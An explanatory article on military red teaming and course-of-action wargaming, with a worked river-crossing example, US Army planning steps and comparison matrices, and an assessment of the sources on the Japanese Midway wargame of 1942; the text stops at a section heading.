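# Red teaming and course-of-action wargaming in military and intelligence planning

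## Red teams, devil's advocates and wargames: the basic terms

In red teaming, people outside a planning group look for faults in the group's plan, or in its estimate of an enemy, before anyone acts on either. In course-of-action wargaming, staff officers play out a plan move by move against colleagues who act as the enemy. A course of action (COA) is one complete option for carrying out a mission, and a staff usually drafts several and compares them before the commander picks one. Armies use both methods when they plan operations, and intelligence agencies use similar methods to check their judgements about foreign governments and armed groups.

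The case for these methods is that the people who wrote a plan are badly placed to see what is wrong with it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is largely a catalogue of the reasons, including optimism, deference to rank, pressure to go along with a group that has already agreed, and "mirroring", the assumption that an enemy thinks as one's own side does.

The term has spread well beyond the military. Computer-security specialists "red team" a company by trying to break into its network, and AI developers "red team" a language model by trying to make it produce things it should refuse. Both are different work from testing military plans and intelligence estimates. Even in computer security, buyers confuse red teaming with ordinary penetration testing, so The Cyber Scheme drew up standard wording for the industry in *Red Team Definition*.

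A contributor to War on the Rocks traces the US Army's present-day red teaming to two much older practices, the devil's advocate and the wargame. Pope Sixtus V introduced the post of devil's advocate in 1587. Its holder had to argue against each candidate for sainthood, so that the Church would hear about the flaws before it canonised anyone. In Prussia in the 1820s, a father and son named von Reisswitz wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a *Kriegsspiel*, German for wargame. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, saw it in 1824, declared that it was training for war, not a game, and brought it into the army. Other countries copied it. The classic form uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, who tell the players only what real commanders in their position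 would know.

### A night river crossing

A hypothetical plan helps distinguish the terms. A brigade must cross a river whose far bank the enemy holds lightly. At 22:00 its infantry paddle across in assault boats and clear the bank. Engineers start building a floating bridge at 23:00 and finish at 03:00, and sixty tanks are across by 05:00, while it is still dark. The staff believes that the ground on the far side will support tanks, that the enemy's armoured reserve, 25 kilometres back, will not move until daylight, and that the engineers can build the bridge in four hours without lights.

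A red team is a group of people whose job is to challenge a plan, an estimate or an organisation from outside the group that made it. The UK Ministry of Defence puts the ideal size at six and wants both specialists who can check the technical parts and good analytical thinkers who know nothing about the subject. For a river crossing, one of the specialists might be a bridging engineer from another brigade. The team could run a pre-mortem, in which its members assume that the plan has already failed, describe the failure, and trace each cause back to a decision that somebody on the staff made. Suppose there was no bridge at dawn because the bridging lorries came two hours late. They were late because they were stuck behind the ammunition convoy, and they were stuck because the movement order put both convoys on the one good road. The team stops there because the staff can rewrite that order.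 According to *Maximize Your Returns*, US Army doctrine directs planners to include red-team functions in the military decision-making process, the staff procedure that runs from receiving a mission to issuing orders.

A red cell is a small group that thinks or plays as the adversary. Its members ask how they would respond to the crossing if they commanded the other bank, rather than criticising the plan. Ideally they work in a separate place, so that they know no more about the brigade's intentions than a real enemy would. They would notice, as the staff had not, that the brigade has no tanks on the enemy's side of the river until 03:00. If the enemy commander moves at midnight he meets only infantry, but if he waits for daylight he meets sixty tanks. The staff assumed he would wait because they would have waited themselves. American officials made a similar mistake in 1941 with far better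 information. They knew from intelligence that Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, and concluded that Japan would not risk an attack. But Japan's leaders expected Washington to settle quickly, and they attacked.

People mix up red teams and red cells constantly. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) has a single entry for both, as the "surrogate adversary", and in 2003 a Pentagon advisory board stretched "red teaming" to cover enemy-players and devil's advocates alike. The distinction is worth keeping, because the two groups need different knowledge. A red team has to see the whole plan; a red cell that sees the whole plan will play an enemy with impossible foresight. At the headquarters that Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes, a red-team member acts as go-between, making sure that the red cell's players understand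 the plan without learning details that would skew the test. (Red Cell, with capitals, is also the name of a CIA office. The agency founded it in September 2001, and *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* counts it among the "challenge mechanisms" of US intelligence.)

The opposing force, or OPFOR, plays the enemy in an exercise or wargame. It has to carry out the enemy's actions, whereas a red cell's work can end with a written estimate of what the enemy commander will do. On a map, OPFOR players move counters; on a training area, the OPFOR may be a whole battalion with its own vehicles. The same people often write the estimate and then act it out.

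A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Here the brigade commander might pick a major who had little to do with the plan and tell him to argue that it will fail, and why. The major may privately think the plan excellent, unlike an authentic dissenter such as the engineer captain, who has seen her company build bridges at night and does not believe four hours is enough. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the technique but warns that if the staff does not take it seriously, everyone comes away more confident in a plan that nobody has tested.

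Alternative analysis, as intelligence agencies practise it, deliberately tests explanations other than the accepted one. NATO's definition is much wider and covers almost any independent critical thinking that improves a decision, so it is nearly a synonym for red teaming. Suppose a drone has filmed lorries leaving the far bank at dusk on three consecutive evenings, and the brigade's intelligence officer concludes that the garrison is thinning out. An analyst looking for alternatives would list other explanations, such as that the lorries bring in mines and go home empty, that the enemy is rotating companies, or that the enemy knows about the drone. She would then ask what each explanation implies that the others don't. If the lorries bring mines, they arrive full, so somebody should find the footage of them arriving.

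A wargame tests the plan against an enemy who reacts to it. One group commands the brigade, another commands the defence, and an umpire adjudicates. The boats go in at 22:00. The enemy commander hears firing, waits half an hour for reports and sends his reserve forward. By 01:00 tanks are attacking the brigade's infantry and the bridge is only half built. The brigade commander must choose between continuing with the bridge and bringing his infantry back, a choice the written plan doesn't cover. The Forge's *Forgotten ADF Red Teaming and Alternative Analysis* summarises Australian military procedure, under which the purpose of such a game is to expose the flaws in a friendly course of action when it meets an enemy one.

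### What counts as a wargame

Definitions of a wargame differ on whether it needs a live opponent. Peter Perla's definition in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), which the University at Albany follows, requires players on opposing sides whose decisions shape the flow of events, and excludes actual military forces. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires only players who make decisions, some source of friction, and consequences to which the players must respond. The friction can come from a live enemy, a pack of event cards or a shortage of money. Perla's stricter definition is better for testing plans. A staff that plays the river crossing against event cards will learn how it copes with misfortune, but not whether the enemy reserve might move at midnight, because no player is trying to win with that reserve.

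In a wargame, people make the commanders' decisions. Software can work out details such as how many tanks a minefield stops, but if it also makes the decisions, the activity is a form of computer analysis. Many people confuse wargames with computer simulations, and Appleget, Kline and Burks complain in *Revamping Wargaming Education for the U.S. Department of Defense* that too many of the department's own people do so. The 2006 joint definition may have encouraged the confusion by referring to "rules, data, and procedures". The Naval Postgraduate School observes that readers usually assume this means computer code, although people can apply rules without a machine. A computer program can run a river crossing ten thousand times with slightly different bridging times and show how often the tanks are late. A wargame happens once, and the same players would play it differently the following week,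 so it can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

Cheap manual games can still be useful. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff approached Mark Herman, who had designed the commercial board game *Gulf Strike*, at 10 a.m. By 3 p.m. he had modified the game and begun to play. In later sessions the war lasted two turns and the American side suffered almost no losses, a result that the Army's analysts disagreed with. The actual war largely matched Herman's result, though a single success is little evidence of how often a board game will outperform a computer model.

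Rehearsals come after the commander has chosen a plan. The brigade's company commanders gather round a large model of the river, and each explains what his company does and when. This is a good way to discover that two convoys are due on the same road at the same time. But nobody plays the enemy on the far bank. Appleget and colleagues make the same criticism of table-top exercises and sand-table discussions, which they say typically lack a thinking adversary.

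A field exercise uses real troops and equipment. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes it from a wargame by what the participants are there to do. Exercise assessors generally look at how well people follow their training and orders, while wargame players are free to depart from them. The two categories overlap. Some field exercises include an OPFOR that is free to win, and the UK Ministry of Defence calls the US Navy's large fleet manoeuvres between the world wars "live wargames".

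### Umpires, free play and scripts

Adjudication means deciding the result of each move. Caffrey's *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* also includes deciding what each side would know about that result. If enemy mortars sink a section of the bridge, the brigade commander hears about it within minutes, but the enemy commander may know only that his mortars fired.

The umpire can decide whether they sank it in four ways. Under rigid adjudication, he consults a table, which gives perhaps a one-in-three chance, and rolls a die; a five or a six delays the engineers by ninety minutes. Under free adjudication, he uses his own experience to set the delay, for example at two hours. Under semi-rigid adjudication, he rolls first and may then overrule the die. Under consensual adjudication, players and umpires argue until they agree. Anyone can inspect a table, but its results are only as good as the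 data behind it. An experienced umpire can deal with moves that no table foresaw, but his own beliefs about war affect his rulings.

Umpires belong to the control group, which also keeps the clock, maintains the scenario and makes sure the game meets its objectives. The group is one person in a small game and can number hundreds in a very large one. Umpires have considerable influence over the outcome, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that they can become a "dominant player". It is also wary of umpires nudging freak results back towards the average, which may prevent a staff from finding out how far its plan depends on luck.

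In free play, the opposing side may choose its own actions and may win. Scripting fixes moves or results in advance. Most games fall somewhere between the two, and a constrained opposing force (OPFOR) is normal practice in NATO. This is often sensible for training: if the aim is to give engineers practice at repairing a bridge under fire, the control group should make sure that the bridge gets hit. But a scripted result should not be treated as evidence that a plan works. Suppose the control group orders the enemy reserve to stay put until 06:00, because the next day's training needs the brigade's tanks on the far side, and the crossing succeeds. A report that the plan "survived wargaming" would be accurate, but the game would not have tested the most important question, which is whether the crossing would succeed if the reserve could move earlier.

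### Facts, the enemy and execution

The staff's beliefs about the river are of different kinds, and they call for different tests.

Whether the far bank of a river can support a tank is a question of fact that does not depend on what the enemy does, and a patrol can swim across to find out. A red team is useful here mainly because it may notice that nobody has sent a patrol. A wargame is a poor way to answer the question because the players treat the planners' map as correct. If the map wrongly shows firm ground, they will move their tanks across it without discovering the error.

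Whether the enemy reserve waits for daylight depends on its commander's decision, which no patrol can observe. A red cell can present the staff with a midnight attack, and a freely played wargame can show what happens next. Neither is a forecast, because a player who attacks at midnight shows only that a competent opponent might do the same.

Questions of execution are about whether a force can carry out its plan, such as whether the engineers can build a bridge in four hours in the dark. A plan can have its facts right, face a passive enemy and still fail because it demands more than the available troops, lorries or hours can deliver. The best test is to have the engineers build a real bridge and time them. Wargames test execution indirectly, through the times and loss rates in their rules, so somebody has to collect accurate figures first. Between the wars, the US Navy used live tests of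 air-attack accuracy and records of supplies used in fleet manoeuvres to correct the rules of the games at its Naval War College.

Real plans have failed for more than one reason. Roy Urquhart, who commanded the British 1st Airborne Division at Arnhem in 1944, admitted that planners had given too little thought to how a built-up area would hamper movement, a factual question they could have looked into. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that they did not anticipate how quickly and fiercely the Germans would react.

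Major-General J. M. Grierson's 1905 wargame examined both the enemy's plan and the British Army's ability to carry out its own. For five months he and his staff umpired a war between Germany and France in which Britain came to France's aid. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the game led Grierson to anticipate the German plan of 1914. It also showed how long the army might take to cross the Channel. The Admiralty had envisaged 42 vessels and seven days, but in the game only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time the Germans had won. The ministry credits the game with new mobilisation plans and with the Entente Cordiale. The second claim cannot be right, because Britain and France signed the Entente in April 1904. The shipping timetable was the firmer of Grierson's two findings at the time, because the Admiralty could have checked it by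 counting ships, while his reading of German intentions remained a good guess until August 1914.

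## How a US Army staff wargames a course of action

The US Army treats wargaming as one step in the military decision-making process (MDMP). The current manual is FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. Recent Army writing, such as Protection Professional Bulletin's *War-Gaming* (June 2025), cites its 4 November 2024 edition. The procedure has changed little in a generation, and its seven steps are the same ones that appear on the cover of the Army's *FM 101-5* (1997).

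The staff of the brigade that has to cross a river would start, on receipt of mission, by collecting maps and working out how much time it has. In mission analysis, it establishes what the higher headquarters wants, studies the ground and the enemy, and lists what it has to assume. In COA development, it drafts several ways of getting across, and in COA analysis it wargames them. In COA comparison, the staff ranks the options against criteria such as speed and risk, and in COA approval the commander picks one, alters one or sends the staff back to start again. In orders production, the staff turns the choice into written instructions for the battalions.

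The staff has to finish all seven steps in about a third of the time available, because the Army's rule of thumb leaves the other two thirds to the units that will carry out the order. If the brigade learns of its mission 36 hours before the boats go in, the staff has 12 hours to plan.

Suppose the staff drafts two options. In COA A, the crossing already described, the engineers build one bridge tonight and sixty tanks are across by 05:00. In COA B, infantry cross at two places tonight and dig in, and the engineers build the bridge the following night at whichever place the enemy defends less. COA B is a day slower, but the brigade does not depend on a single site.

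### Five tests before the wargame

A COA must pass five tests before the staff wargames it. It must be feasible, meaning that the brigade has enough boats, time and road space to carry it out. It must be suitable, meaning that it does the job the higher commander set, within his guidance. To be acceptable, the result must be worth the likely losses. The COA must also be complete, covering the whole mission, and distinguishable, differing in substance from the other options.

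Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang (2021), in *Wargaming*, describe a method they refined over several corps-level exercises, and they expect the wargame to confirm the first four of these qualities. It cannot confirm the fifth, because playing one COA does not show how far it differs from another. The fifth is also the easiest requirement to evade. A staff that has already settled on COA A can copy it, move the bridge a kilometre upstream and call the copy COA B, or it can add a COA so poor that nobody would choose it. Either way the commander has only one real option, and the later steps cannot supply another, however carefully the staff carries them out.

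### Setting up the game

Army doctrine divides course-of-action (COA) analysis into eight steps. Working from an older manual, an instructor with 17 years at the Army's Command and General Staff College lists them in Small Wars Journal: gather the tools; list the friendly forces; list the assumptions; list the known critical events and decision points; select a method; select a way to record the results; play the operation and assess it; and, if the commander wants one, hold a briefing.

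The staff uses a map, unit symbols, and planning figures such as march speeds and rates of ammunition use. Guyer and colleagues recommend laying a map board on the floor so that people can follow from their seats. The list of friendly forces should include any units lent by the higher headquarters, such as an engineer company, so that the staff doesn't leave them out of the plan. The staff should also write down its assumptions so that it can test them in the wargame. In the river example, the first one listed should be that the enemy reserve will not move until daylight.

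Students at the staff college have trouble choosing critical events, the parts of an operation that could decide its outcome. They also have to identify decision points, the places or moments at which the commander will have to choose. For a brigade securing a road, students usually chose a roadside bomb or an ambush, which a platoon handles by drill without a decision from the brigade commander. According to Small Wars Journal, one group solved this problem by finding five plausible events, concerning the enemy, the terrain, friendly troops, civilians and the reserve, and rewording each until it required the brigade commander to make a decision. When the students later carried out their plan in an exercise, they met some of those events and many they had not foreseen. The instructor judged them better prepared than any earlier group, though this is one teacher's impression of one class.

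The staff then decides how to divide the battlefield, and FM 5-0 describes three ways of doing it:

- The belt method cuts the area into strips across the direction of advance. The staff plays everything that happens in one strip, such as the near bank, before moving to the next.
- The avenue-in-depth method follows one route from start to finish, usually the main attack, and then goes back for the others.
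- The box method isolates one small area, such as the bridge site, and examines it in detail.

The box method is the quickest, and it suits a brigade whose whole plan depends on one bridge. But the staff will consider anything outside the box, such as an armoured reserve 25 kilometres away, only if somebody remembers it.

The staff records the results in sketch notes on the map or, more often, in a synchronization matrix, a table that shows what each part of the force is doing at each stage. The instructor in Small Wars Journal prefers to label the columns by event rather than by hour, because one unit's action usually depends on another unit finishing first.

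### Two turns at the river

In each turn, the friendly side describes its action, the enemy player answers with a reaction, and the friendly side replies with a counteraction. In a brigade, the intelligence officer normally plays the enemy commander because she studied him during mission analysis. Soldiers call this wearing the "red hat". The operations officer plays the brigade commander, and an umpire, often the executive officer, decides the results.

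The staff plays COA A first. The movement order has already changed because of the red team's pre-mortem, so only the bridging lorries will use the good road until midnight, and the ammunition convoy will follow. The brigade has eighteen guns with sixty rounds beside each.

Turn one runs from 22:00 to 23:00. The operations officer sends six infantry companies across the river in boats while the guns fire on the far bank, using forty rounds each. The intelligence officer's garrison mortars the boats, and at 22:30, after half an hour of confused reports, she orders her reserve of three tank companies to the river. The operations officer responds by sending a drone to watch the road. The umpire rules that the infantry hold the bank, and the artillery officer records that each gun has twenty of its sixty rounds left.

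Turn two runs from 23:00 to 01:00. The engineers begin the bridge. The enemy tanks, moving at fifteen kilometres an hour, reach a crossroads five kilometres short of the river at 23:50, and the drone sees them. The operations officer orders the artillery to stop them there. The artillery officer needs fifty rounds a gun for that but has only twenty. The convoy carrying the rest does not leave until midnight because the staff gave the bridge priority on the road, so the guns run out of ammunition just before the infantry need them.

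The umpire decides the fight at the riverbank by comparing combat power. He scores each infantry company as 1 and each tank company as 4, which gives the enemy 12 and the defenders 6. Under the staff's table, a defender loses its ground if the ratio of the attacker's score to its own is more than three to two, so the enemy's tanks reach the bridge site.

The staff changes the plan. It brings the convoy forward to the afternoon, stacks forty more rounds beside each gun before dark, and puts the anti-tank missile teams, which were waiting for the bridge, into the second wave of boats. Then it plays turn two again. The guns destroy one tank company at the crossroads, the missile teams add 2 to the infantry's score, and the infantry hold at 8 against 8. A good intelligence officer will then look for a weakness in the new plan. She may send her tanks down a forest track that avoids the crossroads,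 which makes the score 12 against 8, exactly three to two, and the infantry barely hold.

The ammunition shortage is the more solid of the two findings because it follows from counting rounds and lorries. The result at the riverbank depends on the decision to score a tank company as 4. If the umpire had scored it as 3, reasoning that tanks fight badly at night among ditches, the original plan would have survived with 9 against 6. The Dupuy Institute points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, although such estimates strongly affect the outcome of these wargames. Captain Schuler, an Army instructor writing in Protection Professional Bulletin, could not find any casualty tables that the Army had designated as standard. No office is responsible for updating the force-comparison model that circulates at the staff college.

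Practitioners also disagree about whether to include chance. Guyer and colleagues, who subtitled their article "Leave your 8 sided dice at home", have an analyst settle each engagement with a force-ratio program prepared beforehand. Schuler wants chance in the game, including sprained ankles, oil leaks and misunderstood orders, because it raises questions the planners never considered. If a staff uses only ratios, the bridge will be finished at 03:00 in every game, and the staff will never have to ask what happens if it is finished at 04:30. An umpire can introduce that delay without dice by playing the late bridge as a separate turn.

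### What the staff takes away

The main product of a wargame is a better version of the COA, together with a record of who must do what and when. U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) includes an example of a brigade synchronization matrix. A much reduced one for the revised crossing might look like this:

| | Seize the far bank | Build the bridge | Pass the tanks across |
|---|---|---|---|
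| Expected enemy action | Mortars fire on boats; reserve starts moving | Reserve reaches crossroads or forest track | Surviving tanks attack the bridge exit |
| Infantry | Six companies cross; missile teams follow in second wave | Hold the bank; missile teams cover road and track | Hold the bridge exit |
| Artillery | 40 rounds a gun on the far bank | 50 rounds a gun on the crossroads | Fire on call with resupplied ammunition |
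| Engineers | Bring bridging lorries to the bank | Build | Repair damage |
| Supply | Extra ammunition already beside the guns | Second ammunition load moves up | Fuel for the tanks |
| Commander's decision | None expected | By midnight: keep building or stop | When to send the first tanks |

The staff reads across a row to see whether one unit has too much to do, and down a column to see whether two units need the same thing at once. The original fault would have shown up in the bridge column, where artillery needed fifty rounds and supply delivered none.

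The midnight entry is a decision point. The staff has to note what the commander will need to know to make the decision, in this case how many tanks have passed the crossroads, and assign someone to find out. The drone therefore stays over the road instead of following the infantry. The decision also needs a branch, a variant of the plan that the brigade has prepared for a foreseeable event. If more than one tank company gets through, the engineers pull their lorries out of range and the boats bring the infantry back. A sequel, by contrast, is a plan for what follows the operation, such as an advance from the far bank.

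Larger headquarters wargame in stages. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, Harrell (2026) recommends that one group of division planners wargame the operation day by day, and that another group, closer to the fighting, replay it and refine the result into a schedule of two-hour blocks. Harrell observes that subordinate brigades rarely fight from the synchronization matrix itself and instead use a schedule derived from it.

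If the commander wants a briefing, Guyer and colleagues would hold it before the staff analyses the results or recommends a COA. This order is sensible because it lets the commander draw his own conclusions from events, such as the guns running out of ammunition, instead of relying on the staff to explain what COA A's score of 5 on a matrix means.

### The comparison matrix

After wargaming both options, the staff ranks them against criteria, with 1 for the best. The lowest total wins.

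| Criterion | COA A | COA B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 |
| Risk | 2 | 1 |
| Flexibility | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Total with speed weighted 3 | 7 | 8 |

COA B wins with the lower score, 4 to 5. Suppose the division needs the brigade's tanks by morning, and the commander says speed matters three times as much as any other criterion. The staff multiplies the speed ranks by three. COA A then scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and COA B scores 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, so COA A wins even though the plans and the wargame results have not changed.

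Let *s*, *r* and *f* be the weights for speed, risk and flexibility. COA A scores *s* + 2*r* + 2*f* and COA B scores 2*s* + *r* + *f*. The lower total wins, so COA A wins whenever *s* is greater than *r* + *f*. The commander should therefore choose COA A, the fast plan, if speed matters more to him than risk and flexibility combined. He can make that comparison directly, and it is more useful than either total.

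A commander who already favours COA A can get the result he wants by setting the weights after he has seen the ranks. He can do this without being dishonest. If he likes the fast plan, it is probably because he thinks speed is important, so a weight of 3 will seem reasonable to him. His staff can get the same result without weights by adding "surprise" and "tempo" as criteria. If COA A ranks first on both, the unweighted totals become 7 and 8, the same as if they had tripled the weight on speed. The matrix would show five criteria treated equally, with no sign that three of them measure much the same thing.

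Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. COA A gets a 1 for speed whether it is ten minutes or a day faster, and COA B gets a 1 for risk whether it would save five lives or five hundred.

In April 2016 the Army issued a change to its staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), that "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". An easy mistake is to number the criteria in order of importance and then use those numbers as weights. If speed is first, risk second and flexibility third, COA A scores 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 and COA B scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The lower total wins, and COA B is well ahead because flexibility, the criterion the commander cares about least, has the most weight.

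Guyer and colleagues want the staff to compare COAs on criteria fixed beforehand, which stops anyone from choosing criteria to suit the result. Fixing the weights at the same time would stop anyone from adjusting them later for the same purpose. Neither precaution would help if the commander announces his favourite during mission analysis, because his staff will then choose criteria and weights that they expect to please him.

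### Too little time and a convenient enemy

Many staffs skip the wargame. Harrell, writing for the Mission Command Training Program, whose trainers watch Army headquarters in large exercises, reports that most divisions in those exercises do not conduct COA analysis. They tend to fold it into the meeting where they draft the COA, although the analysis requires a finished draft. They then issue the plan as a concept, and units fight without the detail they need to act together. Harrell gives no counts, but the trainers see many headquarters and have no obvious reason to exaggerate. He also rejects the excuse that divisions lack people, since some are authorised more than 580 staff.

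Lack of time is a better excuse for cutting down the wargame. Two COAs, each tried against two enemy options over three critical events, make twelve combinations to play. At half an hour each, the wargame takes six of the staff's twelve hours, and the staff still has to write the orders. Software that drafts COAs may free some of those hours, but meanwhile staffs save time by playing fewer events or fewer enemy options.

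The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2019) opens with a teaching story about leaving events out of a wargame. A battalion at the National Training Center, an exercise ground in California, had to clear an enemy position. To get the order out sooner, the executive officer had wargamed only the assault and not the approach. In the exercise, enemy tanks hit the leading company on the way, and it reached its firing position short of ammunition, with six tanks and three infantry fighting vehicles left. The battalion diverted artillery to help it, which delayed the smoke screen for the main attack by about forty minutes. The battalion took the position with heavy losses. The executive officer reflected that in the wargame "the enemy died where and when we wanted it to." The staff had planned to catch anything it missed at the rehearsal, but by then the order was out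 and the companies had made their own plans around it.

Staffs are just as tempted to cut the number of enemy COAs they wargame. Appleget and colleagues write that a plan gets one wargame at best at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations across whole regions of the world. That wargame tests the commander's favourite COA against the enemy's most likely one. In the river example, the staff would play COA A against an enemy who waits for daylight, as the plan assumes.

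The officer who plays the enemy is often one of the planners. If she is the intelligence officer, she wrote the estimate of what the enemy will do, and playing the enemy differently means admitting to her colleagues that the estimate may be wrong. She also knows the whole plan, works beside the operations officer and wants to finish the game that night. The corps method that Guyer and colleagues recommend gives the enemy side a team of at least four, but the corps's own chief of plans leads it. He must follow the enemy plan that the staff has already drawn up, and the officer who designs the game scripts the enemy's actions in advance. Scripting an opponent causes more trouble in big public exercises, but here too it limits the enemy to actions the staff has thought of.

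Two commenters on the article objected to calling this wargaming. One described it as a way to refine a plan by laying enemy actions over it. Peter Perla's definition of wargaming requires a live opponent, which supports their objection whenever the enemy player has to follow a template. The two turns at the river meet his definition because the intelligence officer was free to move her tanks at 22:30.

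The Marine Corps gives the enemy side a little more independence than the Army does. Its planners have a separate red cell for the enemy and a green cell for civilians and other outsiders, and each cell briefs its own COAs before play begins, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*. Each turn also includes a civilian reaction between the enemy's reaction and the friendly counteraction. In the river example, the green cell might fill the good road with families fleeing the mortar fire, which would again delay the bridging lorries. Army staffs can represent civilians too, but Guyer and colleagues leave that to the civil affairs planner, who also has to look after the corps's own plan. In both services, the commander's evaluation criteria should be in place before the wargame starts.

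Schuler proposes a standard wargame for battalions and brigades, simple enough for a staff to play one phase of an operation in an hour, in a tent, with a paper map. The Army would teach captains and sergeants to play it and more senior students to umpire it. He concedes that many staffs may be managing well enough with their own rules, and that a compulsory game could add too much to their workload. A standard game would spare tired staffs from inventing rules, but it would not by itself provide an opponent who is trying to win.

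Harrell suggests an easier change, though for a different reason. Divisions often keep one officer on a plan from the first draft through the fighting so that nothing gets lost in a handover. Harrell would rather have the drafters brief a different group face to face, in about fifteen minutes, because newcomers ask questions and notice gaps that the drafters can no longer see after days on the same problem. If one of the newcomers also played the enemy in the next wargame, he would at least not be defending his own estimate.

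## Naval wargames of 1942: the Japanese before Midway and the British in the Atlantic

In the spring of 1942, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, wanted to capture Midway, an American atoll north-west of Hawaii, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. From 1 to 4 May he gathered his senior commanders aboard the battleship *Yamato* to wargame the operation. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and was its chief umpire, so he was judging his own staff's plan, as executive officers often do in brigade headquarters.

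These officers knew wargames well. Wong recounts in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* that German officers introduced the practice to Japan in the late nineteenth century, and the naval staff college later taught it. But the *Yamato* game had to cover Midway and the Aleutian Islands, then New Caledonia and Fiji, strikes on Australia, and finally Johnston Island and Hawaii, all in four days. Few of the players had had time to study the plan. When Vice Admiral Kondo Nobutake asked how the navy would supply Midway after taking it, Ugaki admitted that this might be impossible. Yamamoto told Kondo that he did not intend to change the plan. Naval Wargames' *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a hobbyist's study of the origins of the Midway stories, quotes an account of the exchange.

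### The dice aboard the *Yamato*

During the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the carriers of Vice Admiral Nagumo Chuichi while his aircraft were away bombing the island. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Okumiya Masatake, threw dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, so *Akagi* was only slightly damaged. *Kaga* still sank, but it was back in the fleet when play moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji.

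A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers. Writers have used the story as a parable ever since, and its details have changed. In the original account, an umpire ruled the ships sunk and a superior reversed one of the sinkings. In a version the U.S. Naval Institute printed in 2002, the umpires cancelled the sinkings themselves to avoid offending their superiors.

Ugaki had a good reason to reduce the number of hits. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the Japanese umpires "perfectly justified", because the attackers were level bombers, which drop their bombs from high altitude and rarely hit a moving ship. The curator Rob Doane makes the same defence in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on Nagumo's carriers, and all of them missed.

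The defence depends on an inference, probably a correct one, because the memoir that describes the incident mentions only "land-based aircraft". According to Nagumo's battle report, the Japanese expected Midway to have flying boats, fighters and one squadron of Army bombers, but no dive-bombers. In fact the island also had 27 dive-bombers and six torpedo aircraft, which did no better than the B-17s. Cox (2017), in *H-006-4*, describes wave after wave of attackers failing to score a hit that morning, until three squadrons of dive-bombers from the American carriers arrived almost together at 10:20. Nine hits by aircraft from Midway would have been remarkable, whatever their type.

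Rubel, who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes a student game there in which a small fleet could score a hit only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It hit five times in a row, a chance of about three in ten thousand, and crippled a much larger fleet. Few wargames are run twice, so an unlikely outcome like this becomes the result unless an umpire intervenes.

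The UK Ministry of Defence's worry about umpires who smooth out bad luck applies here too. Even under Ugaki's revised ruling, *Kaga* had sunk, so he could have asked what the fleet would do after losing a carrier. Bringing her back for the Fiji game is harder to defend than reducing the hits. According to a reader's comment on Naval Wargames, the historian Alan Zimm argues that this game was an exercise on charts for a later operation, and that without the carrier there would have been no operation to rehearse. That is a fair reason to restore a ship in a rehearsal, but it means the game could not show whether the fleet could carry out the whole programme. After the losses at Midway, Japan postponed the South Pacific operations and then cancelled them.

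### How good is the evidence?

No record of the game survives, and almost all of this account comes from one book, *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which Fuchida Mitsuo co-wrote in 1951. Fuchida had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, commanded *Akagi*'s air group at the time of the game, and attended all four days. Doane calls him the only eyewitness to have written about it. This slightly understates the evidence, because his co-author, Okumiya, was the umpire who threw the dice. Still, a book they wrote together is much weaker corroboration than two separate diaries would be.

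Fuchida was an unreliable witness on other matters. An emergency appendectomy kept him from flying at Midway, so he spent the battle aboard *Akagi*. He wrote that the Japanese strike aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive-bombers appeared, but according to official records they were in the hangars and far from ready. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard USS *Missouri*. Wargame Space's *Divebombers Mr Rico Zillions of Em* (2014) notes that well-known American histories repeated two of his claims about the battle. Fuchida had reasons to blame Ugaki, who had died in August 1945 and could not reply. His Japanese readers were angry with their wartime leaders, and Naval Wargames suggests that Yamamoto's admirers wanted to protect his reputation.

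A second story, even more damaging to the planners, has weaker support. In the story, the officer playing the American side sent his carriers out early and hit three of Nagumo's, but the umpires ruled the move impossible. *H-006-1*, a US Navy account from Naval History and Heritage Command, says he did "exactly what Nimitz did", referring to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American fleet commander. *Shattered Sword* (2005), Parshall and Tully's history of the battle, tells the story and dismisses the whole game as "scripted silliness". Naval Wargames followed the book's footnote to a 1946 pamphlet by Chihaya Masataka, a former naval officer who had the story second-hand and did not say who told him or when in the games it happened.

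Fuchida and Okumiya do not mention the early sortie, though it would have strongly supported their case. According to Gordon Prange's *Miracle at Midway* (1982), the American fleet did not come out at all during the May games, which bothered Genda Minoru, Nagumo's air staff officer, because it seemed so unlike the Americans. Perhaps Chihaya's informant was describing a later round. The story is hearsay until better evidence turns up.

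If the ruling did happen, it may have followed from the plan. The Japanese expected to surprise Midway, and a surprised American fleet could not have left Hawaii in time to ambush them. An umpire who accepted that premise would have had to send the American carriers back. The premise was false because American codebreakers were reading Japanese naval messages. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Yamamoto refused to consider that the Americans might know his plan.

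### The question about the American carriers

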